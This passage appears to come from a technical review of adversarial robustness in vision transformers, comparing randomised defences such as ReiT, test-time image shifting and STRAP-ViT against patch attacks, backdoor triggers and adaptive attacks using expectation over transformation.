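Swin-T lost the most clean accuracy, falling from 93.40% to 60.23%, but better training can avoid much of this loss. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a tiny Swin model to 79.34% clean accuracy and 43.98% accuracy under AutoAttack. ReiT raised the accuracy of Gong's Swin-T under AutoAttack from 35.72% to 41.63%, which is still below what Mo and colleagues achieved without randomness. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ReiT appeared to raise Swin-T's PGD accuracy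 from 27.60% to 58.40%, but the comparison model had a clean accuracy of only 30.00%, so its training had probably failed.

On the full ImageNet dataset, Gong and colleagues tested only DeiT-T. With PGD-based adversarial training, ReiT raised accuracy under PGD from 21.68% to 22.15% and lowered clean accuracy from 49.63% to 48.79%. The model therefore lost more accuracy on clean images than it gained on attacked ones. Gong and colleagues did not report an AutoAttack result for ImageNet.

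### Attacks that stop at the boundary

ReiT's most striking improvement, from 0.92% to 26.60% under DeepFool, may partly reflect how early that attack stops. DeepFool stops as soon as the image has crossed the boundary between two classes, with an overshoot of only 2% in these tests. A random model's boundary moves slightly with every draw, so an image that is barely on the wrong side for one draw may be back on the right side for the next. An attacker could prevent this by pushing the image a little further.

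Gong and colleagues' tests of different strengths support this explanation. At a strength of 0.01, the random term is a hundred times smaller than at the usual 0.1. Yet it spoiled more than a fifth of DeepFool's results on DeiT-T, raising the model's accuracy from 1.04% without ReiT to 22.59%. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, from 49.33% to 49.38%.

The CW results are also weak evidence. CW left the ordinary ViT-S with 71.08% accuracy, although PGD fooled the same model on every image, so CW was a poor test even without ReiT's randomness.

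### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

AutoAttack should be a harder test than PGD because its four attacks include improved versions of PGD. In the results for DeiT-T on CIFAR-10, the two models that use no randomness at test time are less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, as expected, but ReiT is not. The model in the second row combines adversarial training with two training techniques by Mo and colleagues.

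| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.03% | 48.83% | 48.67% | 45.54% |
| With the techniques of Mo and colleagues | 81.18% | 49.37% | 49.13% | 46.83% |
| With ReiT | 80.73% | 49.92% | 49.73% | 50.39% |

AutoAttack found more adversarial examples than 100-step PGD on the first two models and fewer on ReiT. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested six transformers on CIFAR-10, each with three kinds of adversarial training. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD for all 18 models without ReiT, but higher for 11 of them once ReiT was added.

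A model cannot really be more robust to a set of attacks than to a weaker attack of the same kind, so the randomness must be interfering with AutoAttack. Its gradient attacks check whether the loss is still rising, shrink their steps when progress stalls, and return to the best image found so far. On a random model, a single favourable draw can look like progress and send the search back to an image that is not especially good. Square Attack, the query-based part of the suite, has the same problem because it compares each new image with the best loss it has recorded.

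AutoAttack also stops working on an image at the first wrong label, which may be the result of one unlucky draw.

Plain PGD is less sensitive to these problems because its step size does not depend on the loss. Each step uses a new random draw, so the attack partly averages out the randomness over 20 or 100 steps.

*Supplementary Material for Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer* (2024) includes a small test with expectation over transformation. The attacker averaged just two random draws at each of 20 steps and attacked only DeiT-T. ReiT's accuracy was 49.74%, compared with 49.13% for adversarial training alone. This 0.61-point gain is far smaller than the 4.85-point gain measured with AutoAttack.

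AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the two models without test-time randomness by 3.1 and 2.3 points more than 100-step PGD did. If a version suited to random models lowered ReiT's accuracy by a similar margin, ReiT would score about 47%, one or two points higher than adversarial training alone. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has published such a test for ReiT.

Gong and colleagues ran the DeiT-T evaluation ten times with different random tokens. Accuracy under PGD averaged 50.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, so a gain of half a point in a single run could be due to chance. If each of the 10,000 test images had its own independently drawn tokens, the standard deviation could be at most half a point. Many images therefore probably shared the same tokens, for example because the model processed them in one batch.

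The supplement also reports a test of Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Accuracy was 72.71% without ReiT and 79.69% with it, about one percentage point below ReiT's clean accuracy. As in the tests with query-based attackers, a little randomness was enough to keep the search from making much progress. Generating the random tokens increased the computation per prediction by at most 2.24%.

### Stronger random tokens

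Gong and colleagues tested whether making the random tokens stronger would make the adversarially trained DeiT-T more robust on CIFAR-10.

| Strength of the random tokens | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.03% | 49.33% |
| 0.01 | 81.84% | 49.38% |
| 0.05 | 80.97% | 49.53% |
| 0.1 | 80.73% | 50.07% |
| 0.2 | 78.86% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 60.24% | 38.13% |

Clean accuracy falls as the strength increases, and accuracy under attack also falls above 0.1. Gong and colleagues suggest that a strong random signal prevents the model from extracting useful information from the image. The sudden drop at the end makes sense because the disturbance grows with the square of the strength, so it is 16 times as large at 0.4 as at 0.1.

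At its best setting, ReiT raised accuracy under PGD by 0.74 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The gain depended on the optimised second token. With only the first random token, accuracy under PGD was 49.34%, almost the same as without ReiT. Gong and colleagues explain that two unoptimised draws often produce similar outputs, so an attacker can reuse information from the last gradient.

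### Randomness in training only

Mo and colleagues used randomness to improve adversarial training. Their two techniques change only how the trainer generates attacks during the first 5 to 20 epochs. The finished model is deterministic, so AutoAttack works on it as intended.

The first technique, attention random dropping, removes parts of the gradient. In each transformer block, the gradient normally flows back along two routes, through the attention module *A* and through the connection that carries the input past it. If *z* is the block's input and *z*′ = *A*(*z*) + *z*, the attack uses

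$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'}\left(u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1\right),$$

where *u* is randomly 0 or 1. Setting *u* to 0 closes the route through attention for that attack step, while the model's prediction stays the same. The probability of closing it starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. At the very start, a model that classifies with its class token passes no gradient back to the patches at all, because attention is the only link between them. The "attack" is then just random noise.

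Perturbation random masking instead erases the adversarial changes on a random share of the patches before each attack step. This share also falls from 1 to 0. When it is 1, every step starts again from the unaltered image, so the final perturbation is 2/255, the size of one step, instead of 8/255.

The table compares ordinary adversarial training with training that uses both techniques. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

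| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, both techniques | AutoAttack, ordinary | AutoAttack, both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 83.16% | 84.90% | 49.06% | 50.03% |
| Swin-S, CIFAR-10 | 79.34% | 84.46% | 44.88% | 46.17% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 62.34% | 69.10% | 28.81% | 34.62% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 73.33% | 74.36% | 37.91% | 38.61% |

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose in all four cases, whereas ReiT usually reduced clean accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack are about one percentage point, similar to the likely gain from ReiT. They are larger where ordinary adversarial training had worked poorly. For ConViT-B, a transformer with some features of a convolutional network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.21% to 49.33% and clean accuracy from 61.54% to 85.80%.

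Both techniques begin with weak attacks and gradually strengthen them, so the gentle start may matter more than the randomness. A useful comparison would be to raise the perturbation budget gradually over the same epochs without random masking. Mo and colleagues also chose the warm-up length separately for each model from four options, which may have slightly inflated the results. When Gong and colleagues retrained DeiT-T with both techniques under their own settings, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.29 points but clean accuracy fell by 0.85 points.

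*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) also found that randomly dropping patches and applying dropout after the attention layers each made fast adversarial training more stable. This kind of training saves time by using single-step attacks, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

ReiT may have benefited in a similar way, because its models were also trained with random tokens. On CIFAR-100, a ViT-S trained on single-step attacks was 13.36% accurate under AutoAttack without ReiT and 26.56% accurate with it. Clean accuracy also rose, from 47.62% to 57.67%, which test-time noise could hardly have caused. Testing the trained ReiT models with their random tokens switched off would show how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

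*Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) combines adversarial training with two encoders and random patch masking. It reports 90.3% clean accuracy and 49.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and credits the masking with improving robustness to adaptive attacks. The clean accuracy is almost four points higher than that of ReiT's ViT-S at a similar robust accuracy, although the attacks may not be comparable.

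### Filters with different gradients

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) extends the idea behind ReiT's second token. It puts four small convolutional filters in front of a frozen classifier and uses them at random. Training penalises similarity between the filters' gradients, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles.

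In the first set of tests, which included DeiT-S and ViT-B/16, the attacker knew the classifier but not the filters. On ImageNet, a convolutional ResNet-v2 was 84.66% accurate on clean images and 74.30% accurate under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Guesmi and Shafique also tested attackers who averaged gradients over the filters, and report that DRIFT did better than earlier defences against these attackers too.

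Their theory says that a perturbation computed through one filter will seldom work through another if the gradients are dissimilar. But an attacker who knows all four filters can add up their gradients. Suppose that the four gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, the best result the penalty can achieve. The cosine of the angle between their sum and each individual gradient is then

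$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 4} = 0.5 ,$$

so a small step along the sum still increases the loss through every filter, at half the rate of a step aimed at that filter alone. Dissimilar gradients make the attack less efficient without blocking it. With only two options, as in each ReiT head, the attacker would keep 71% of the rate.

### Shifting the image at test time

Other recent defences leave the model's weights unchanged and combine several altered versions of each image. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the image by up to *d* pixels in each direction. It runs the model on every shifted copy, realigns the resulting features with the original image and averages them. With *d* = 3 there are 7 × 7 = 49 copies. In a vision transformer, even a shift of one pixel changes which pixels share a patch.

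The standard version uses every possible shift, so it is not random despite its name. An attacker who knows the method can therefore compute the exact gradient without sampling. Lao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 46.37% without the defence. With the defence, it was 55.17% if the attacker ignored the shifts and 52.39% if the attacker used the gradients of every copy. The gain against the second attack was about two thirds of the gain against the first, and clean accuracy stayed at 85%.

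This is a better result than ReiT's, but it may not carry over to transformers or to models without adversarial training. For an ordinary ViT-S on ImageNet, Lao and colleagues report 42.52% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255, and say the defence recovered 55.8% of the accuracy lost to the attack. These figures imply an undefended accuracy of about 4%. Clean accuracy rose from 74.90% to 75.16%. Lao and colleagues do not say that this attacker knew about the shifts.

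They did run an attack through all the shifts on ViT-S, but used it only to measure how similarly the perturbation affected the different copies. Their argument for the defence is that averaging *N* unrelated effects reduces their size to 1/√*N*, or 14% for 49 copies. In the transformer's last block, the average correlation between the effects was 0.36. If all the effects are equally large and this correlation applies to every pair, averaging reduces them only to

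$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{49} + \frac{48}{49}\times 0.36} \approx 0.61 .$$

The perturbation would therefore keep about 61% of its effect on the features, which could still be enough to change the prediction.

Lao and colleagues add that an attack through all 49 copies needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one ImageNet-sized image on a ResNet-50, which they consider impractical on standard hardware. Many graphics cards have more memory than that. An attacker could also compute the average features first and then process each copy's gradient separately, which takes longer but needs little more memory than a normal attack.

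Defences for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, have mostly been tested against attackers who know less. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) creates 63 randomly altered views of each image, uses them to correct the image's features and averages the resulting predictions. With a ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, its average accuracy under attack across eight datasets was 45.8%, 2.9 points better than the best earlier defence. In these main tests, the attacker had the original CLIP model's weights but did not know about the defence.

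Jang and colleagues also measured how similarly an attack changes the features of different random views. For ViT-B/16, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 between pairs of views. The perturbation therefore shifted the features in partly the same direction, even though the attacker had not designed it to remain effective under random changes.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) tests three other defences, TTC, AOM and R-TPT, using attacks on the undefended CLIP model, which it calls the "standard white-box" test. It argues that the test is realistic because attackers can download the public model but may not know what the operator has added. In effect, these are transfer attacks from an undefended model to a defended one. Lao and colleagues follow TTC's test procedure, so the same qualification applies to their finding that adding their shifts to TTC raises its accuracy on attacked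 ImageNet images from 38.49% to 48.10%.

Adversarial training can even appear to be the weakest defence in such tests. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) compared three defences on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using 200 attacked images. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 27.5% for adversarial training, 45.9% for adding random noise to the input and 70.3% for their own method, which weakens selected neurons and involves no randomness. But they trained the adversarial training baseline on only about 200 pairs of images and did not report an attack designed for their own defence.

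A few studies have tested attackers who account for random changes at test time. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shifts images randomly by up to seven pixels, and its attacker averages gradients over ten shifts per step. The defence did worse against this attacker than against ordinary PGD but still gave useful protection. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a much worse outcome for SAFER, which combines predictions from randomly altered copies of an image. When the attacker computed gradients through the defence with one random draw per step, accuracy fell from 80–84% to 13–18%. With eight draws per step, it was 6–7%.

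## Experiments with attacks confined to a few patches

An attacker can reduce a vision transformer's accuracy to almost zero by changing a single 16 by 16 pixel square, half a percent of the image. Randomising a few patches chosen by chance does little against this, because they usually don't include the altered square. *STRAP-ViT* (March 2026) looks for tokens with unusual values and randomises only those. On ImageNet this lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and kept accuracy under single-patch attacks between 76% and 79%, but those attackers did not account for the defence.

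### One token that attracts every query

Suppose an adversarial patch covers exactly one patch of the model's grid. If each of the 768 colour values there changed by the full range from 0 to 1, the changes would total 768, compared with about 4,720 for a perturbation of 8/255 over the whole image. The total is smaller, but all of it goes into one token instead of being spread over 196.

One token can matter a great deal because the softmax is exponential. A query that scores all 197 tokens equally gives each of them 0.5% of its attention. If the attacker raises one token's score by *z*, that token's share becomes

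$$\frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+196},$$

which is 50% at *z* ≈ 5.3 and 99% at *z* = 10.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token can do this to most queries at once. The queries in an attention head often lie close together, away from the keys. Moving a single key towards that cluster makes that key the best match for nearly all the queries. The move is easier when the query and key weights are large, and training makes them large. In the first layer of ViT-B, the product of the query and key weight matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61 after training, compared with 0.8 at random initialisation.

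Ordinary projected gradient descent exploits this weakness poorly, because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto's group therefore added a term to the attack's loss that directly rewards a higher score between the class token and the adversarial patch. They tested the modified attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 by 16 adversarial patch in the top left corner. The "momentum" column shows results for a version of the attack that carries over part of the gradients from earlier steps.

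| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 by 384 images | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |

Placing the patch in the corner may make the ResNet look more robust than it is, since Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network. A random-search attack that used no gradients was much weaker and left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy.

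### Concentrated and scattered changes

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe as a DeiT-small, so that differences in training could not explain the result. They attacked images that both models had classified correctly. One adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of these images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. Two patches raised the rates to 95.4% and 59.3%.

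Unlike attacks, natural damage such as noise or blur harmed the transformer less than the ResNet. With 96 of the 196 patches heavily corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 18.2%. Attention maps suggest that the transformer gives little weight to randomly damaged patches, but that an attacker can draw its attention to a chosen patch. Patch attacks fooled an MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into patches but has no attention, on 31.4% of images, about as often as the ResNet. This supports the view that attention makes the transformer more vulnerable to these attacks.

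The attack in *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) selects the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer and favours changes that draw still more attention to it. In one experiment, the researchers let the attacker alter 0.5% of the pixels, about one patch's worth, and varied the number of patches over which those pixels were spread. The table shows accuracy under attack.

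| Patches sharing the altered pixels | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| All 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The transformer is weaker than the ResNet when the changes are concentrated, but not when they are scattered. Which model is weaker also depends on the strength of the changes. When the attacker could alter each value in one patch by at most 8/255, DeiT-S was 66.8% accurate and ResNet-50 was 51.2% accurate. When the limit was 128/255, DeiT-S was the less accurate model, at 14.5% compared with 24.6%.

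The two groups disagree about weak changes. At 8/255, Gu, Tresp and Qin fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on only 2.9%, while Fu and colleagues found ResNet-18 less accurate under attack. Fu's group used the officially released models, which had different training recipes, and attacked the most influential patch in each image. Which architecture is more robust therefore depends partly on training and on where the attacker places the patch. For strong changes to a whole patch, both groups found transformers more vulnerable. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reports the same result, and also that transformers compensate for adversarial patches smaller than a token.

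### Alignment with the patch grid

An adversarial patch that exactly fills a grid square controls one token completely. If it moves by a pixel, it controls parts of several tokens, and its pattern no longer lines up with the weights that turn pixels into a token. Gu, Tresp and Qin made patches that fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images. The rate fell to about 0.3% after a shift of one pixel, and to about 8% after a shift of 16 pixels, onto the next grid square. For DeiT-tiny, the rates after these shifts were roughly 2.5% and 29%. Gu, Tresp and Qin describe an aligned patch as still "highly effective" after the move, which overstates the result for DeiT-small.

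These attackers had not prepared for a shift. When they optimised a patch at a random position that could overlap several grid squares, it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images.

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, went further and trained a single patch to make the model predict a class of the attacker's choice on many images, wherever the patch was placed. The patch had to be much larger. On ViT-B/16 it succeeded on 6.7% of images at 48 by 48 pixels, 69.6% at 64 by 64 and 97.1% at 80 by 80, which covers 13% of the image. Printed copies also worked in photographs.

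Swin restricts attention to small windows. Gu, Tresp and Qin found it as robust as convolutional networks and suggested that one patch cannot draw attention from other windows. But Shao's 48 by 48 pattern succeeded on 59.5% of images against Swin-B, far more than against ViT-B/16. A pattern of that size covers many of Swin's small tokens, so robustness to one altered patch may not extend to larger patterns.

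Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, simulated creased patterns on clothing to try to stop four fine-tuned transformers from recognising a person. They succeeded on 40% to almost 100% of images, depending on the model. But the patterns took up 30% to 60% of the image size, so some of the effect may come from hiding the person.

The shift experiments suggest that patch permutation could disrupt a single-patch attack, since swapping positional embeddings is equivalent to moving patches by whole grid squares. But this could work only if the altered patch is among those randomly chosen to move. At the permutation rates of 1% to 10% used against query attackers, that happens in at most about one prediction in ten. Randomly dropping patches at the same rates removes the altered patch just as rarely. A defender would have to drop 90% of the image to remove it nine times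 out of ten, and in tests by Naseer and colleagues, DeiT-B was only 37% accurate with that much blacked out.

### Many random draws as a test for backdoors

A defender can also randomise one image many times and count how often the prediction changes. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) used this to find backdoors. To plant one, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square in the corner, to some of the training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained model works normally on images without the trigger. With fewer than 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, a ViT classified 98.9% of clean test images correctly and assigned 98.5% of images with the trigger to the target class.

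Clean accuracy and attack success responded very differently to random processing:

| Trigger | Processing | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local square | Dropping patches | Fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, even with almost half the image gone | Fell sharply, even after a small loss |
| Reflection blended into the whole image | Shuffling patches | Fell sharply | Fell slightly |

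Dropping patches can remove a local trigger and usually leaves enough of the object for a correct classification. Shuffling patches breaks up the object, but every patch still contains part of the blended trigger. Doan and colleagues suggest that the transformer has learned to recognise that trigger wherever its parts appear.

Their detector works in three steps:

1. It applies both kinds of processing to an image several times and counts how often the predicted class changes.
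2. It compares these counts with those for a set of clean images.
3. It flags the image if dropping changes the prediction unusually often or shuffling changes it unusually rarely.

Running many trials makes up for the low chance that any one trial removes a small trigger. If a trigger sits in one of 64 squares and each trial removes six, a single trial has a 9% chance of removing it, but 20 trials have an 86% chance of doing so at least once.

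For a ViT, the detection results were as follows.

| Trigger and dataset | Triggered images flagged | Clean images not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Local square, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| Local square, traffic signs | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Local square, TinyImageNet | 95.8% | 64.8% |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 83.2% |
| Reflection, traffic signs | 84.1% | 95.6% |
| Reflection, TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 87.7% |

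The detector flagged more than a third of clean images on TinyImageNet, which is a serious drawback. Doan's group also used the method to filter training data. After they removed suspicious images and retrained the ViT on CIFAR-10, the local trigger succeeded 10.0% of the time, about chance level for ten classes, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.9%.

These results do not carry over directly to adversarial examples. The backdoor attacker fixes the trigger before training ends and cannot redesign it for the defence. Someone making an adversarial example works on the finished model and can choose a new pattern and position for every image. They can spread the change over several patches, or optimise it over many random drops so that the model still predicts the wrong class after most of them. The prediction would then be as stable as for a clean image, and counting changes would not detect the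 attack. The contrast in the first table also depends on an association the model learned from the altered training images, which an ordinary model has not learned.

### Randomising only the unusual tokens

*STRAP-ViT* adds a detection step between the patch embedding and the first transformer block, and needs no retraining. Let *z* be a token with its positional embedding added. The defence converts it into a list of positive numbers that sum to one, *p* = softmax(*z*/*T*), where *T* controls how even the numbers are. It compares *p* with *q*, the average of such lists at the same position over a set of clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

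$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

*H* is the entropy, which is highest when all the numbers are equal. The divergence is 0 for identical lists and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For example, if *p* = (0.9, 0.1) and *q* = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.611 − 0.163 − 0.347 = 0.10.

The defence ranks tokens by the square root of this number and changes the most unusual ones, with a minimum of two to eight tokens depending on the setting. For each of them it draws a random selection and order of three transformations:

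- Projection shrinks a token whose values are too large until it fits within a set size.
- Affine contraction multiplies the token by a matrix that shrinks it and adds a constant vector.
- Softmax replaces the token's values with positive numbers that sum to one.

Three transformations allow only 15 different sequences per token, although the defender can also randomise each transformation's settings. Some draws may have little effect, because if the projection limits the token's Euclidean length, it only rescales the token, and the normalisation layer before attention largely undoes the rescaling.

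The tests used ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 on ImageNet and Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories. The Adversarial Patch, LAVAN and GDPA attacks each placed one square of 40 to 50 pixels on the image, and RP2 placed two to five smaller ones. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/16 over all images.

| Attack | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, defended | Caltech-101, no defence | Caltech-101, defended |
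|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 80.1% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Adversarial Patch, 50 × 50 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 1.3% | 87.5% |
| LAVAN, 50 × 50 | 0.3% | 78.5% | 2.4% | 87.8% |
| GDPA, 50 × 50 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 4.3% | 89.2% |
| RP2, five of 25 × 25 | 3.1% | 73.4% | 4.8% | 86.8% |

With DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet under the 50 by 50 Adversarial Patch rose from 5.0% to 83.8%.

Several published figures appear to be wrong. The results for RP2 with two, three and four squares match those for GDPA at its three sizes to the last digit. One top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five top predictions, is 100.3%. The defence also appears to raise DINOv2's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 83.8% to 86.0%, although it can only remove information. The large gains against single patches recur across models and datasets, but differences of a percentage point or two are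 not reliable.

The stated aim is to transform tokens covering at least half of the adversarial patch. The minimum of two tokens would not be enough for a 40 by 40 square, because they cover only 32% of it. Even four tokens cover only 41% of a 50 by 50 square.

### What the attacker knew

In the main tests, the attacker knew the model's weights but made the patch without considering the defence. The paper also describes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image and trains the patch to remain effective under all the transformations. The resulting patches lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline, and training with the transformations made them weaker. The paper does not break these results down by model, patch size or number of attack steps.

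This attack may be harder than necessary, because a patch only has to escape detection, in which case it passes through unchanged, or survive the transformations. An attacker could pursue each goal separately and keep whichever patch works better. The tests also left out attacks that target attention directly, such as those by Lovisotto and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, although these were already four years old.

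*STRAP-ViT* reports 78.8% accuracy under the 40 by 40 Adversarial Patch, compared with 74.3% for the best earlier defence without a guarantee. It also lists certified defences at 39% to 62.1%, but the comparison is unfair to them because their figures are proven to hold for every patch of a given size.

### The saving in clean accuracy, and missed patches

Randomising only suspicious tokens seems to preserve more clean accuracy than randomising enough of the image to hit an unknown patch reliably. It loses 0.4 points on ImageNet and 1.8 on Caltech-101, far less than dropping most of the image does. Mild permutation and dropping reduced accuracy even less in the tests with query attackers, but they would rarely touch the adversarial patch.

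The saving comes from the detector, and it is unclear how much the randomness contributes. *STRAP-ViT* reports no test of a fixed transformation on the same tokens, or of a random transformation on every token. If the detector finds the right tokens, deleting them might work equally well. Randomness would then help only against an attacker who designs a patch to survive the transformation.

A detector that misses the patch leaves the attack at full strength and may also damage harmless tokens. Suppose accuracy is 78.8% when the defence finds the patch and 3.6% when it does not, as in the tests with the 40 by 40 Adversarial Patch. Missing the patch on one image in five would reduce overall accuracy to about 64%.

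Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that 11 defences for models that locate people in images missed some adversarial patches. They measured average precision, which rewards finding every person without false alarms. Against ordinary noisy patches, a defence called SAC raised average precision from 33.9% to 52.4%. Against patches designed to look like natural pictures, SAC detected almost nothing, and average precision stayed at 73.5%, the same as without a defence. These natural-looking patches were harder to detect but were much weaker attacks. Another defence, PAD, mistook people for patches and removed them from photographs.

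Zheng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. Many defences failed, but DIFFender, which uses a random image generator to find and repair patches, lost less performance than the similar NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to DIFFender's randomness, which makes the attack harder to train. But in the ordinary tests, DIFFender averaged only 56.2%, compared with 76.5% for NutNet.

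Newer attacks are harder to detect. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) place the patch where the model is sensitive but a person would hardly notice a change, and they keep each pixel's base colour. They report that these patches defeat several leading defences. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) disrupts the attention of object detectors with a faint perturbation over the whole image instead of a patch. A defence that randomises a few unusual tokens would leave most of that perturbation in place.

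## Re-evaluations with attacks that account for the randomness

Several random defences that seemed strong at first lost most or all of their robustness when other researchers used attacks that accounted for the randomness. Accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero for random resizing and padding, and from 52.3% to 25.2% for a more elaborate defence with 26 kinds of transformation. Both defences protected convolutional networks. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on patch permutation or patch dropping, although it would take only a few hours of computing.

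### Resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding in 2018. For a classifier that takes images 299 pixels wide, the defence rescales each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide and fills the rest with zeros. The smallest version has 33 × 33 possible positions and the largest has 2 × 2. Across all sizes, there are 12,528 possible outcomes.

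In Xie and colleagues' strongest test, the attacker looked for one perturbation that worked on a small, fixed set of outcomes of the randomisation. The model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible and doubted that it would converge.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a better attack to reduce the 32.8% accuracy to 0.0%, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. They thought Xie's attack had overfitted, producing perturbations that worked on the chosen random outcomes but not on others. In their own attack, they drew new random outcomes at every step.

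This is expectation over transformation (EOT). Let *f*ᵣ be the model with its randomness set to the draw *r*. Each step of the attack makes *m* independent draws, computes the gradient for each and moves along the sign of their average:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_j}(x^{t}),\,y\big)\right]\right).$$

With one random draw per step (*m* = 1), this attack is ordinary projected gradient descent on a model that changes at every step. The attack on resizing and padding used 30 draws at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations per image.

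The precision of the average depends on how much the gradients differ from draw to draw, and hardly at all on the number of possible draws. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is roughly normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. A single draw then gives the right sign 60% of the time, an average of 16 draws 84% of the time, and an average of 64 draws 98% of the time. These figures are the same whether the defence has 12,528 possible outcomes or 6.6 × 10²², the number of ways of rearranging ten patches.

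Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also broke stochastic activation pruning, a defence similar to patch dropping that randomly sets some of the values inside a network to zero. Its designers had tested it only against an attacker who took a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of about 8/255. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

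### Gradients through a shuffled transformer

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that expectation over transformation (EOT) works for any randomised function, including a model with internal randomness. EOT is easy to apply to patch permutation and patch dropping, because the model is differentiable once the permutation or the set of dropped patches has been sampled.

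Let *X*(*x*) be the patch tokens that the model computes from an image *x*, and let *E* be the positional embeddings. For one draw, the input to the first transformer block is

$$X(x) + PE \quad\text{(permutation)}, \qquad S\,\big(X(x)+E\big) \quad\text{(dropping)},$$

where the matrix *P* shuffles the embeddings of the selected patches and *S* keeps only the rows of the remaining patches. Both matrices are constants as far as the gradient is concerned. Ordinary backpropagation therefore gives the exact gradient for that draw, and the attacker does not have to approximate the defence. Attention perturbation works the same way, since a draw only fixes which entries of the queries and keys to leave out.

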